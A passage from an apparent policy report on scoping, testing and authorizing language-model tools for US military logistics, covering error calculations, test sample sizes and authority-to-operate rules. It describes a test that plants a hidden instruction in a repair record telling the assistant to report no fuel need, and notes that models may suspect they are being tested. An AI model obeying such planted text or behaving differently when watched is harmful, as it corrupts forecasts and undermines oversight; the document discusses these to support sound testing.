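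serious errors = uses × error rate × share missed in review × share with serious effect

The figures below are invented and cover one year. One column describes a broad agent that a headquarters uses for all kinds of work, and the other describes a narrow summarizer whose reports go to a clerk.

| Input | Broad agent | Narrow summarizer | Does the scope change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes, but the other work still has to happen somewhere |
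| Error rate | 2% | 1% | Perhaps; only tests can tell |
| Share missed in review | 50% | 20% | Perhaps; it depends on the reviewers |
| Share with serious effect | 10% | 1% | Yes, through the tools and the output's destination |
| Serious errors in a year | 10 | 0.02 | |

The broad agent causes ten serious errors a year and the summarizer causes one every fifty years, a 500-fold difference. A factor of ten comes only from the summarizer being used a tenth as often. The broad agent causes one serious error per 1,000 uses and the summarizer one per 50,000, so the fairer ratio is 50.

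Of the remaining three inputs, the scope directly controls only the last, the share of missed errors that are serious. If the tool cannot act and its output goes to a clerk who orders spare parts, most of its mistakes will do little harm. The lower error rate is an assumption until someone has tested the model on this task with enough trials. The better review is also an assumption, because reviewers' actual error rates may be very different from 20%. If both assumptions fail and the summarizer matches the broad agent on those two inputs, the result is 1,000 × 2% × 50% × 1% = 0.1 serious errors a year. Per use, the summarizer would then be only ten times safer than the broad agent, which is still a large improvement and would come entirely from where the output goes and what the tool can do.

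The product treats errors as separate events, but one faulty update could repeat the same mistake in every forecast for a week. It covers accidents but not attacks, in which an adversary would choose the inputs most likely to get past review. It also counts a stranded convoy and a strike on the wrong building as one serious error each. An official could use it to see which assumption affects the result most, but I don't think the official should trust the 0.02 as a forecast.

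### eJARVIS, a narrow tool that moved to more sensitive data

The Air Force and the company VIA started eJARVIS in 2022 for the modest task of combining energy and building records from older databases. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Celebrates eJARVIS Milestone* describes pilots at three bases, automated handling of utility bills, and work on dashboards for replacing ordinary cars and trucks with electric ones. The first users logged in with their identity cards. On 7 March 2024, the application received a continuous authority to operate, which replaces lengthy traditional assessments with daily checks for vulnerabilities.

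VIA's eJARVIS received IL4 approval in May 2024. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS* (2026) announced the move to IL5 on 17 April 2026.

It is less clear than the publicity suggests what data the design keeps from the language model. In its official release, the U.S. Air Force claims only that the architecture "reduces the need to share data" with language models, without specifying which data they still receive. The supplier, VIA, had made a stronger claim two years earlier. Its paper *An AI-Enabled Electric Vehicle Fleet Optimization and Energy Resilience Platform* (2024) states that the application's question-and-answer feature "never shares data directly with the GenAI model".

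VIA's description suggests how this could work. An energy manager asks which buildings used the most electricity in July. The model turns the question into a database query, ordinary software runs the query and draws a chart, and the manager can inspect both the prompt and the query. The model would need the question, and presumably the names of the tables and columns, but none of the meter readings. Even then, the question itself can contain sensitive information. For example, "Why did the backup power at the radar site fail on Tuesday?" reveals that the backup power failed. The official wording is safer to rely on.

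The eJARVIS case only partly supports the argument for narrowing. The tool has a limited subject and a data-sparing design, and it gained approval for more sensitive data. However, the official release does not attribute the approval to the design, and it gives no error rates. The tool's scope was also widening. Three days after the release, VIA (2026) advertised code generation and "agentic skills", potential access for millions of personnel, and "broader and more critical use cases". The company had also changed the underlying language models nine times while keeping its authority to operate. eJARVIS seems to be gaining access to more sensitive data and more freedom to act at the same time, which conflicts with the idea that more sensitive data should come with less freedom.

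### Objections

The scope of a deployed system tends to grow. The Maven Smart System, which supports targeting, now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analyzing data. The system had more than 100,000 users in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps began expanding access across the service (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). When logistics and targeting share a platform, moving from one to the other may require little more than a change of permissions.

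Users can also expand the scope of use themselves. GenAI.mil's users built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, under one IL5 authorization and with no fixed list of tasks. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such an order pushes people to find uses before asking whether they are in scope.

The calculation shows how much creep can increase serious errors. Suppose the summarizer's uses rise to 10,000, hurried reviewers miss half the errors, and its reports start to inform operations, so that 10% of the missed errors are serious. The result is 10,000 × 1% × 50% × 10% = 5 serious errors a year, up from 0.02, even though the code is unchanged. Officials can compare the current use with a written scope, and an end date requires them to do so. Limits in software help more, because someone has to remove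 them deliberately. But of the three changes in this example, software could easily have prevented only the first, by capping the number of uses.

Several narrow tools can also add up to a broad one. One tool might summarize intelligence reports, another extract locations, a third list available aircraft and a fourth draft an order. Each could pass its own review as office software, but together they cover much of the work of choosing a target. Their errors also accumulate. If each tool is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 96% of the time. The joint guidance describes a similar problem in a chain of agents with limited scopes, where investigators struggle to tell which agent caused a mistake.

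The reply is that officials should review the chain as one system and judge it by its final output. Recording each tool's destination makes the chain traceable, but only if someone reads all the scopes together. Software offers little help so far. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of a series of permitted actions as one of the field's main unsolved problems. The objection therefore still holds, at least where different offices approve the tools.

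A summary can influence a decision without recommending anything. If an intelligence report says a building is "possibly" a command post and the summary drops that word, the commander may take it as confirmed. The order of the items and what the summary omits can also affect the decision. Some of GenAI.mil's most popular agents already draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and a person should review each draft before submitting it.

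A fixed form can reduce this effect by requiring every statement to link to its source passage and keep the source's expressions of doubt. It cannot remove the effect, because people use summaries to avoid reading the sources. The better safeguard is to set the level of scrutiny by the decision the summary will inform, so a summary for a strike decision should receive the same scrutiny as a targeting tool.

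Tight limits also make a system less useful. The official who complained to Vincent in September 2026 about GenAI.mil's lack of API access also objected to being unable to build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. The official, who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, estimated that 20 minutes with it matched four hours on government systems, though this is one person's impression and not a measurement.

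Part of the complaint seems inconsistent with the 103,000 agents that other users had built by April. Perhaps the official meant agents that can reach into other systems. Those may become available. *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), an August briefing from the Defense Standardization Program, describes agents that can connect directly to live data sets. An assistant in the inbox, however, would constantly read text from strangers, because anyone can send an email. The joint guidance uses an email-monitoring agent as its example of prompt injection.

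The complaint is still a good reason not to restrict everything equally. A program office can often admit more users, let the system read more and connect it better to internal data at modest risk, while keeping strict limits on its power to change records, send messages or influence the use of force. The joint guidance recommends starting with little access and extending it as evidence accumulates. That would give the official back some of the lost hours without giving the system control of the inbox from the start.

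### A scope statement for the supply assistant

The program office could put the assistant's whole scope in one paragraph:

> The assistant forecasts the fuel, food and spare parts that the brigade's own units will use over the next three days, and drafts a schedule for delivering them to the brigade's permanent depots. Only the planners and logistics officers on the attached list may use it. It runs on a service approved at IL5 and has read-only access to unclassified stock, consumption and repair records and road distances. It may call two tools, one that queries those records and one that calculates travel times, and it connects only to the stock database and the model. It writes a table to one draft folder, and a logistics officer must check and sign the table before anyone acts on it. Nobody may use the assistant or its drafts to find, assess or rank targets. This approval ends after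 twelve months.

The operations section's request to rank enemy targets conflicts with almost every sentence in the statement. It is a different task, which the statement expressly forbids, and the operations staff are not listed as users. The records contain no information about the enemy, and the intelligence that would provide it is Secret. The output would be a ranking for a commander deciding on a strike, rather than a schedule for a logistics officer deciding on trucks.

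The software's error rate and the share of its errors that have serious effects cannot be assumed to be the same for strikes as for deliveries, though an operations officer might argue that both tasks are ranking and that the software sorts deliveries very well. Any evidence of a low error rate comes from deliveries, and the share of serious effects is small there because the brigade can usually send a second truck.

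The operations section could avoid the word "target" by asking the assistant to forecast an enemy battalion's fuel use from unclassified estimates of its vehicles. If the statement had authorized "fuel forecasting" in general, this would look like the approved task on approved data. But the commander would also learn from the answer when the battalion would be unable to move, which is a good time to attack it. The statement excludes this request by limiting forecasts to "the brigade's own units".

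## Testing the model for the approved task

Neither the written scope nor the host's security controls ensure that the supply assistant's forecasts are right. The scope limits what the assistant may forecast, and nearly all the controls concern the machine and who can get into it. If the program office replaced the assistant's model with one that halved every fuel figure, an assessor who inspected those controls again would reach the same finding.

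An assessor can check a firewall rule completely, but not a language model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and the models are often too opaque to inspect. Testers have to try a sample of cases and infer how the system will behave in the others.

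### Accuracy on the real task

Accuracy testing comes first because it is inexpensive. If the model forecasts badly, the office can reject it before hiring mock attackers or taking planners away from their work.

The office has to decide in advance what counts as an error. An overestimate sends out fuel that comes back unused, while an underestimate can strand a battalion, so averaging the two kinds of error would hide an important difference. The office might count a forecast as wrong if it is more than 10% below or more than 30% above what the unit used.

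Testers draw test cases from past records. For example, they give the assistant the information planners had on 3 March and compare its forecast with what each unit used from 4 to 6 March. They need to take care with days when a shortage limited use. If a battalion ran out of fuel on Tuesday and so used little on Wednesday, an assistant that correctly forecast Wednesday's need would look wrong.

The developers should not see these cases. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers keep from the developers. The manual excludes generative AI, so it does not bind the office here, but the rule is worth adopting. It matters even more for a commercial model, because outsiders seldom know what the supplier trained it on. The training data may well include published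 Army manuals, but it should not include the brigade's stock records, which are CUI.

A tool can also have high accuracy and still be useless when the event that matters is rare. Suppose the assistant warns of shortages, and one unit in fifty runs short on a typical day. Software that never gave a warning would be right 98% of the time. The manual therefore calls for precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of warnings that prove correct. Recall is the share of real shortages that the assistant warned about, so software that never gave a warning would have a recall of zero.

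Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute for any of this. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) argues that reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict how well a system supports a user's actual work. Its suggested measures include users' success rate and time on a task, with and without the system. The brigade would compare planners using the model with planners using their existing spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet does as well, the office has little reason to accept the model's risks.

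Target ranking, which the operations section wants, would be much harder to test. Planners can check a fuel forecast against actual use three days later, but no record shows what the correct ranking of targets was last March. Officers would have to grade the lists, and good officers would disagree. The enemy would also try to disguise important targets, for example by making a command post look like a field kitchen.

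### Odd inputs, hidden instructions and leaks

Real records contain mistakes and gaps. A clerk enters liters as gallons, a stock count goes negative, or a unit receives a new vehicle for which nobody has consumption figures. The model should often decline to forecast in such cases, but language models are not good at declining. O'Brien traces this partly to training on human approval, which rewards a model for agreeing with its user. She recommends that tests include questions that the documents cannot answer, questions whose correct answer is "no", and prompts that contain a false statement the model has to contradict.

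Her paper also suggests paired cases, such as the same question with and without a typing error, so that testers can trace any difference in the answers to the error. In the supply assistant, a form builds the prompt, so testers would put the errors in the records instead. They should also run identical cases several times, because a language model can answer the same input differently. Some variation is harmless, since two forecasts that differ by 2% would lead to the same delivery. But if one run in ten halves the figure, a single good run is not much evidence.

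To test whether the assistant follows hidden instructions, testers take a real repair record and add a sentence to its notes field telling the model to report that the battalion needs no fuel. They run the forecast with and without the sentence, and the assistant fails if the figures differ by more than they usually vary between runs. Testers repeat this with other wordings, languages and positions in the record. Somebody who knows how the defenses work should write the attacks, because a capable enemy will study those defenses too.

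In Section 1512 of the *FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Department 180 days from December 2025 to write a security policy for AI. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), the policy must address dangers including prompt injection, data leakage and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

To test for leaks across permissions, testers need two accounts and a record that only one of them may read. They put an invented part number in the record, log in to the account without access, and ask for the number directly, then indirectly, then through a summary. They then search the answers, logs and saved drafts for it. This search will miss leaks that don't repeat the number, so some questions should have answers that depend on the record's contents. For example, if the restricted record lists 40 spare engines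 and the assistant includes them in the brigade total it gives the user without access, the information has leaked.

This test is short for the brigade's own assistant because all the listed planners may read the same tables. Testers mainly have to confirm that the assistant cannot reach anything else, such as the personnel files. If two brigades shared one installation, the office would need to run the full test.

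### Trials with the people who will use it

A model can pass all these tests and still work badly for its users. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers evaluate workload, usability, and whether users can predict the system's behavior and notice when it goes wrong. O'Brien adds deadlines and mental load to this list, since a tired planner with ten minutes left will type differently and check the output less.

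The program office could have planners and logistics officers work through a simulated week, some with the assistant and some without. Testers would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many the officers miss. The measured miss rate would replace the assumption, used in the earlier calculation of serious errors, that reviewers of a narrow tool miss 20% of its mistakes. It would still be a rough estimate. If officers miss 20 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. The measured rate would probably also be too low, because people who know they are in a trial read more carefully than they will in the sixth month of a deployment.

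### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the assistant's true error rate is *p*. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a system this bad would rarely produce a clean run. Testers who see a clean run can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below *p*. The number of trials they need follows from setting the chance equal to 5%:

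(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For small error rates, 3 divided by *p* is close enough.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under 5% | 0 | 59 |
| Error rate under 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Error rate under 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Error rate under 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
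| Under 1% in each of twelve conditions | 0 | 3,588 |

The last row matters for a system that works under different conditions. Three kinds of supply in four seasons make twelve conditions, and running 299 trials in each takes 3,588 trials. A team that spread 299 trials over all twelve would have about 25 for each. Even if every trial succeeded, it could claim only that the error rate for, say, winter fuel is under about 11%. Adding the six types of unit gives 72 conditions and 21,528 trials, which is feasible for software that runs overnight but not for trials with people. Each further function adds conditions, and slides from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center list a language model's many functions as a reason it is harder to test.

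Requiring a clean run is strict, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The team can allow one failure by running 473 trials instead, but it has to decide that beforehand. If it keeps drawing fresh samples until one has no failures, it will eventually pass a system that should fail. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. Adjusting the prompt after each failure and rerunning the same cases is worse, because the test set then becomes part of the development data.

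The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials drawn from supply records are not. A year of records contains 363 three-day periods, of which at most 121 can avoid overlapping, because neighboring periods share two days. Units also share the weather. If testers take ten units on each of thirty days, they nominally have 300 trials. In the worst case, where all ten units' forecasts succeed or fail together each day, these count as only thirty independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is under 10%.

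The other assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Even a large set of records from a year in barracks is weak evidence of how the system will perform for a brigade in combat. The trials also cannot resemble an attack, because an error rate is an average over the cases the system happens to meet, and an adversary picks the cases. If one wording in 10,000 would fool the assistant, random testing will almost never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Attackers can also keep trying, and a trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. A percentage alone would therefore mislead, so a report on the hidden-instruction tests should set out who attacked the system, for how long, with what knowledge, and which attacks succeeded.

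### Models that suspect a test

Another reason to doubt that a trial resembles real use is that recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported this in December 2026.

When a model suspects it is being tested, testers can no longer assume that it would act the same way if it believed the situation was real. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, although suspicion does not prove that the model acts differently. The Department's testers would have to find out how often the particular model they are judging suspects a test.

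The difficulty is probably small for the supply assistant. Its prompts come from a form and a database, so testers can replay real requests word for word, and nothing in the text will show the model that it is being tested. They can also run the assistant alongside the planners' usual method for a month, with nobody acting on its drafts. Testing an agent is harder because, to see whether it would misuse its tools, testers usually have to invent an office, some colleagues and a temptation, and a capable model may recognize that the situation is staged.

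### A published result from military medicine

The Department has reported one test of language models on military work, a pilot in military medicine. The Chief Digital and AI Office led the pilot and used crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people try to make a system fail. It worked with the Defense Health Agency and the program office for military health software, and participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's healthcare system, but the Department would not share much more about the findings.

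The result shows that people who look for failures in these models find many, but it does not give an error rate. The participants were looking for problems, so their prompts were not a representative sample of a clinic's work. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, since 800 findings in 2,000 attempts would be a much higher rate than 800 in 200,000. A hospital commander could use the list of findings to decide what to fix or test next, but not to estimate how many patients' summaries will be wrong.

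### What official guidance requires

Official guidance covers language models less fully than older kinds of AI. The operational test manual of December 2024 excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, and the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 defers the subject to future releases. Both documents are based on experience with systems such as image classifiers, where each input has a known correct label, but there is no such label for a written summary.

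The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) tried to fill part of the gap. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of assessments for project leaders, covering a product from design to use. The set adds 33 tools specific to generative AI to an earlier kit, along with a screening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits its need. That is a fair question for the supply assistant, since ordinary statistical software can forecast fuel needs. The office calls the kit a "technical resource" for a federated approach, which suggests it is more an aid for project leaders than a requirement.

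Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for evidence, including sample sizes and the attacks a system must withstand. One service's approval therefore has no formal standing in another. If the Air Force had tested a model for predicting engine repairs and the Navy wanted it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would test it again from the start.

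U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) orders a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models across the whole Department, due in 2027. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, with levels of assessment that depend on the risk of the final use. The team must also develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. This process could provide a recognized way to approve a task as well as a host, which the current scheme lacks.

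The law sets these dates:

- 1 June 2026 for creating the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organizations that will lead in each field
- 1 June 2027 for the framework
- 1 January 2028 for assessing all major AI systems already in use

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and that suppliers release new models many times a year. They concede that thresholds in law might soon be outdated. Their more serious objection is to the framework's coverage. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the Department, which excludes the supply assistant, with its dozen planners, and would exclude a tool that ranked targets for forty intelligence officers. The framework may still guide how the Department assesses such systems, but the law does not clearly require the Department to apply it to them.

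Courtney describes a January 2026 memorandum from the Department's secretary that makes deployment of new models within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion". Automated trials could fit into that month, but a serious attempt to attack the model followed by a simulated week with real planners would be hard to fit in. Those two tests are the most likely to reveal something unexpected.

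### The shrinking test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons independently of the services that buy them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. Its budget may now fall by two-thirds, from $336.1 million enacted for fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million requested for fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

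The request follows a reorganization that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 the month after and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites the same report for a starting figure of 126, so the two counts evidently cover different posts. The number of programs the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year.

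In his order, Hegseth said the office performed redundant and nonessential functions and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that in August 2026, after the budget request, the Department still said the cuts would save money. In their letter to Hegseth, two Democratic members of Congress quoted the order's estimate of more than $300 million a year in savings. The 2027 request would save about $224 million compared with 2026.

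GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes, but it found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Outsiders can also check less than before because, according to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

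These cuts mainly affect AI inside weapons. The office would probably never have reviewed a brigade's supply assistant, and the services' own agencies carry out most operational tests. But the same office issued the manual that excludes generative AI, so a much smaller staff has to write the promised update. The Department's responsible-AI office is also short of staff, having filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

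For a small system like the assistant, the Army program office may have to arrange most of the testing itself. The office has a schedule to meet and wants to deliver the product, so someone else should at least choose the test cases and count the failures.

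## Obtaining authority to operate

The program office puts its test results into a package of evidence for the authorizing official, who decides whether the supply assistant may run. Other organizations have already done much of the security work, because the office builds on a cloud service that has passed a civilian review and a military one.

### From FedRAMP to the authorizing official

A service first goes through FedRAMP, the civilian review. DISA then checks it against additional requirements of its own and grants a provisional authorization if it meets them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, keeps DISA responsible for this step. It also requires an authority to operate for finished applications that offices rent online, so an office that rents a chatbot still needs an authorizing official's decision.

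The mission owner starts by writing a business case, which DISA requires for each use of a cloud service. The case must follow a standard template and consider the cloud services that DISA itself provides. The mission owner's approving authority must agree to it, and so must the cybersecurity service provider, which will watch the system for attacks. For the supply assistant, the office would have to explain why a dozen planners need their own application when GenAI.mil already exists. Its reason is that the assistant must read the stock database directly, which GenAI.mil did not allow. If GenAI.mil later allows that kind of connection, the business case becomes much weaker.

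Next, the mission owner and the cloud provider sign a service agreement that divides the security duties between them. It covers who owns the data, which country's law applies, how each side reports incidents and what happens after a data spill. DISA also lists 13 controls that an office at IL5 may need to add to the agreement, and it does not currently check all of them before granting a provisional authorization. One is non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence so that people can't plausibly deny what they did. The supply assistant needs this because a logistics officer signs each schedule. The mission owner must check that the provider meets any requirements the agreement adds.

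The office then selects the controls for its own part of the system. It rates the harm that disclosure, corruption and loss would do. For the brigade's stock records, it rated disclosure moderate, corruption high and loss moderate. CNSSI 1253, a standard for national security systems, converts those ratings into a list of controls from NIST's catalog. Overlays add controls for special circumstances such as intelligence work, and the authorizing official can adjust some of the values. Many controls are mundane. For example, DISA's rule on failed logins locks an administrator out after three attempts until another administrator unlocks the account. An ordinary user may get ten attempts and a lockout that ends automatically after 30 minutes.

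An assessor checks whether the controls are in place and work. DISA sorts the weaknesses an assessor may find into three categories:

- Category I: exploiting the weakness would directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- Category II: exploiting it could cause such a loss.
- Category III: the weakness makes other protections less effective.

A hidden instruction in a repair record is hard to place on this scale. It could corrupt a fuel forecast immediately, which suggests Category I, but the schedule has no effect until a logistics officer signs it. An assessor could therefore justify either of the top two categories.

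When a recommended setting would break the software, the authorizing official must approve the risk of leaving it off. DISA advises trying settings in a test environment first, since it cannot test them against every combination of software.

### The official's decision

The authorizing official can make four decisions, two of which are authorities to operate. A full authority to operate lets the system run for a fixed period, usually up to three years. An authority to operate with conditions either lets the system run while the program office fixes named weaknesses by set dates, or restricts its use until the office fixes them.

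An interim authorization to test allows the system onto the network for a short time, for testing only. That would suit the month-long trial alongside the planners' usual method. The office would need a further decision before any truck left on the assistant's schedule.

The official can also refuse, which keeps a new system off the network or forces a system already in use to stop. Refusal is awkward late in a project, when the office has spent its budget and users expect the product. A sensible program manager therefore shows the official the design early, while changing it is still cheap.

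### Who secures what

The supply assistant inherits controls, such as the guards and locks at the data center, from its host. The program office cites the provider's evidence for these controls instead of sending its own inspector. How much the assistant can inherit depends on how the office obtains the model. DISA's division of duties covers cloud services in general, and the table applies it to a language model.

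| Part of the system | Model in a finished application | Model on a rented platform | Model on government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, servers, physical network | Provider | Provider | Mission owner |
| Operating system | Provider | Settled in the agreement | Mission owner |
| Stored model weights | Provider | Provider, if it serves the model | Mission owner |
| Application around the model | Provider | Mission owner | Mission owner |
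| Data, accounts, adjustable settings | Mission owner | Mission owner | Mission owner |

The entry for the operating system on a platform reflects a contradiction in DISA's guide. One passage makes the provider responsible for the operating system, while another makes the mission owner responsible for securing "guest" operating systems, which run inside the provider's virtual machines. If the agreement doesn't assign this responsibility, each side may assume the other is installing the security patches.

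The supply assistant belongs in the middle column. The office rents the platform and the model but writes the form, the database search and the program that checks the output table, so an assessor has to examine all three. The neighboring brigade, which wants a copy on its own servers, would be in the right-hand column if it also ran the model there. Doing so would keep its prompts away from any supplier's staff, but its own people would have to patch the machines, guard the server room and check that nobody had tampered with the model file.

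### Accepting another organization's authorization

The neighboring brigade could reuse existing security evidence under a policy called reciprocity, in which one part of the Department accepts another's evidence. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted John Sherman, then the Department's chief information officer, explaining a memo on the policy with a hypothetical Air Force approval. He said officials elsewhere should accept the Air Force's evidence unless they find a "tangible, substantive reason" to think the Air Force did the work badly.

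A Department of Defense memo on reciprocity is stricter. It lets organizations test for conditions unique to their environment but forbids repeating tests that another organization has done. An official who thinks the original work was deficient needs the chief information officer's approval before ordering more. The memo also requires organizations to share their authorization documents, which lets others review the evidence before accepting it.

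The second brigade's official could therefore accept the findings on the copied assistant's code but would still need new evidence on the servers, the network connections and the administrators. According to Courtney, the Army has an extra difficulty because an authorization on its office network does not carry over to equipment in the field. If the first brigade took the assistant on an exercise and ran it on servers in a truck, the assistant would need a separate assessment.

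These rules concern security evidence and do not oblige anyone to accept another service's finding that a model forecasts well.

The Department has restated the policy several times. Reciprocity is one of the principles of its 2025 cybersecurity reform, a January 2026 memorandum gave the Chief Digital and AI Officer authority for "rapid" reciprocity, and the September 2026 instruction requires authorizing officials to accept standard evidence from shared software platforms. The repetition suggests that many officials still prefer their own assessments, which is understandable because the official who signs is responsible for the risk even if someone else did the checking.

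### Continuous authorization

An ordinary authority to operate is based on an assessment at one point in time, but software keeps changing afterward. Under a continuous authorization, the authorizing official approves the process for building, checking and monitoring the software, so updates that stay within agreed risk limits can be deployed without a new decision each time. MeriTalk quotes Department guidance that lets an organization with this status "continuously assess and deploy subsystems" inside the approved boundary.

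The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires a system to have an ordinary authority to operate before it can receive a continuous one. A new system like the supply assistant therefore cannot avoid the first full review by asking for continuous authorization. The developers must also use certified software platforms and automated pipelines, which build and test each change. The system owner must collect security logs and show them on dashboards against thresholds that the authorizing official has approved.

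Supporters argue that the arrangement is safer as well as faster. Federal News Network reports that organizations using it generally believe decisions based on current threats protect systems better than an inspection from months or years ago. This is plausible for ordinary software flaws. If researchers find a vulnerability in a common software library, a pipeline can identify every affected application the same day, while an annual review might miss it for months.

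A pipeline detects only what its checks cover, so the office would have to add its forecast tests and set a threshold for them. *Accelerated Mission Software* supports this approach by requiring, for each "AI-enabled capability," measurable performance benchmarks, a check before deployment that the system meets them, and monitoring while it runs. The wording is broad enough to include more than tools that help write code, though an office could argue that it covers only those because the passage is in a section on AI in software development. The supply assistant's office would be wise to follow it either way.

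Even with automation, the instruction requires development teams to arrange periodic, independent government tests of how well their software resists attack.

### What changed in 2025

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework, which it criticized for relying on "static checklists and manual processes". The Construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, reciprocity and continuous monitoring.

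Much of the sequence is the same as in the old framework. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart of the new phases, matches them to the framework's seven steps. The design phase covers preparing, categorizing the system and selecting controls. The build phase covers implementing the controls, the test phase assessing them, the onboarding phase authorization and the operations phase monitoring. The process still includes a decision by an authorizing official.

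Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, did not expect the new process to be faster. She told Breaking Defense (2025) that it looked like "a rearranging of current processes under a new name without substantial change". The mapping supports her view of the steps, but the Department's hope for faster approval depends mostly on automating them. An announcement cannot show whether each program has the tools and staff to do that.

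The new sequence also places "initial operating capability" in the build phase, two phases before authorization. This is confusing because the term normally means the point at which the first users can start work with a system. A program office should not take the placement as permission to start using the system before it is authorized.

The public record suggests that the older instruction remains in force. The Department of Defense's Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), took effect in July 2022. CSIAC, one of the Department's information centers, still listed it among current rules in its *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) in November 2025, about six weeks after the announcement. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* records no replacement through 3 August 2026. This is good evidence but not proof, because CSIAC can be late.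 It did not note until July 2025 that a memo on cloud security had expired in February.

The September 2026 instruction does not settle the matter. It directs authorizing officials to issue and maintain authorizations "in accordance with risk management processes", which could refer to either the old framework or the new Construct. The supply assistant's office should therefore prepare the evidence that the 2022 framework calls for and produce as much of it as possible automatically, as the Construct and the new instruction require.

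### How long it takes and what it costs

Estimates of how long authorization takes vary widely. Courtney, the Navy engineering officer, puts it at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Cameron Stanley, then the Department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said in mid-2026 that it can take up to two years, according to Edwards. An industry working group on continuous authorization, cited in FedTech (2025), estimates six months to three years for a first approval and says that delay raises operating costs, sometimes by more than $1.5 million per system.

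None of these figures is an average from a published set of cases. Stanley and the working group were also arguing for faster methods, so they had reason to mention slow examples. The ranges are compatible if simple systems on approved platforms take a few months and complicated ones take years. A program office could reasonably plan on six months for the supply assistant, without counting on faster approval. The $1.5 million figure is for bad cases, and an assistant for a dozen planners could hardly justify that expense.

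Paperwork takes up part of the time, and the Department is piloting AI agents to do some of it. Stanley said that generative AI could handle many compliance tasks, sparing people from typing "massive pages of documents". An agent could probably copy settings from a server into a form more reliably than a tired engineer. But it could also write a convincing description of a control that nobody has put in place, so the assessor should check the system as well as the document.

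### ChatGPT's path to GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that month. On 16 June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected the product to open in early July. It opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

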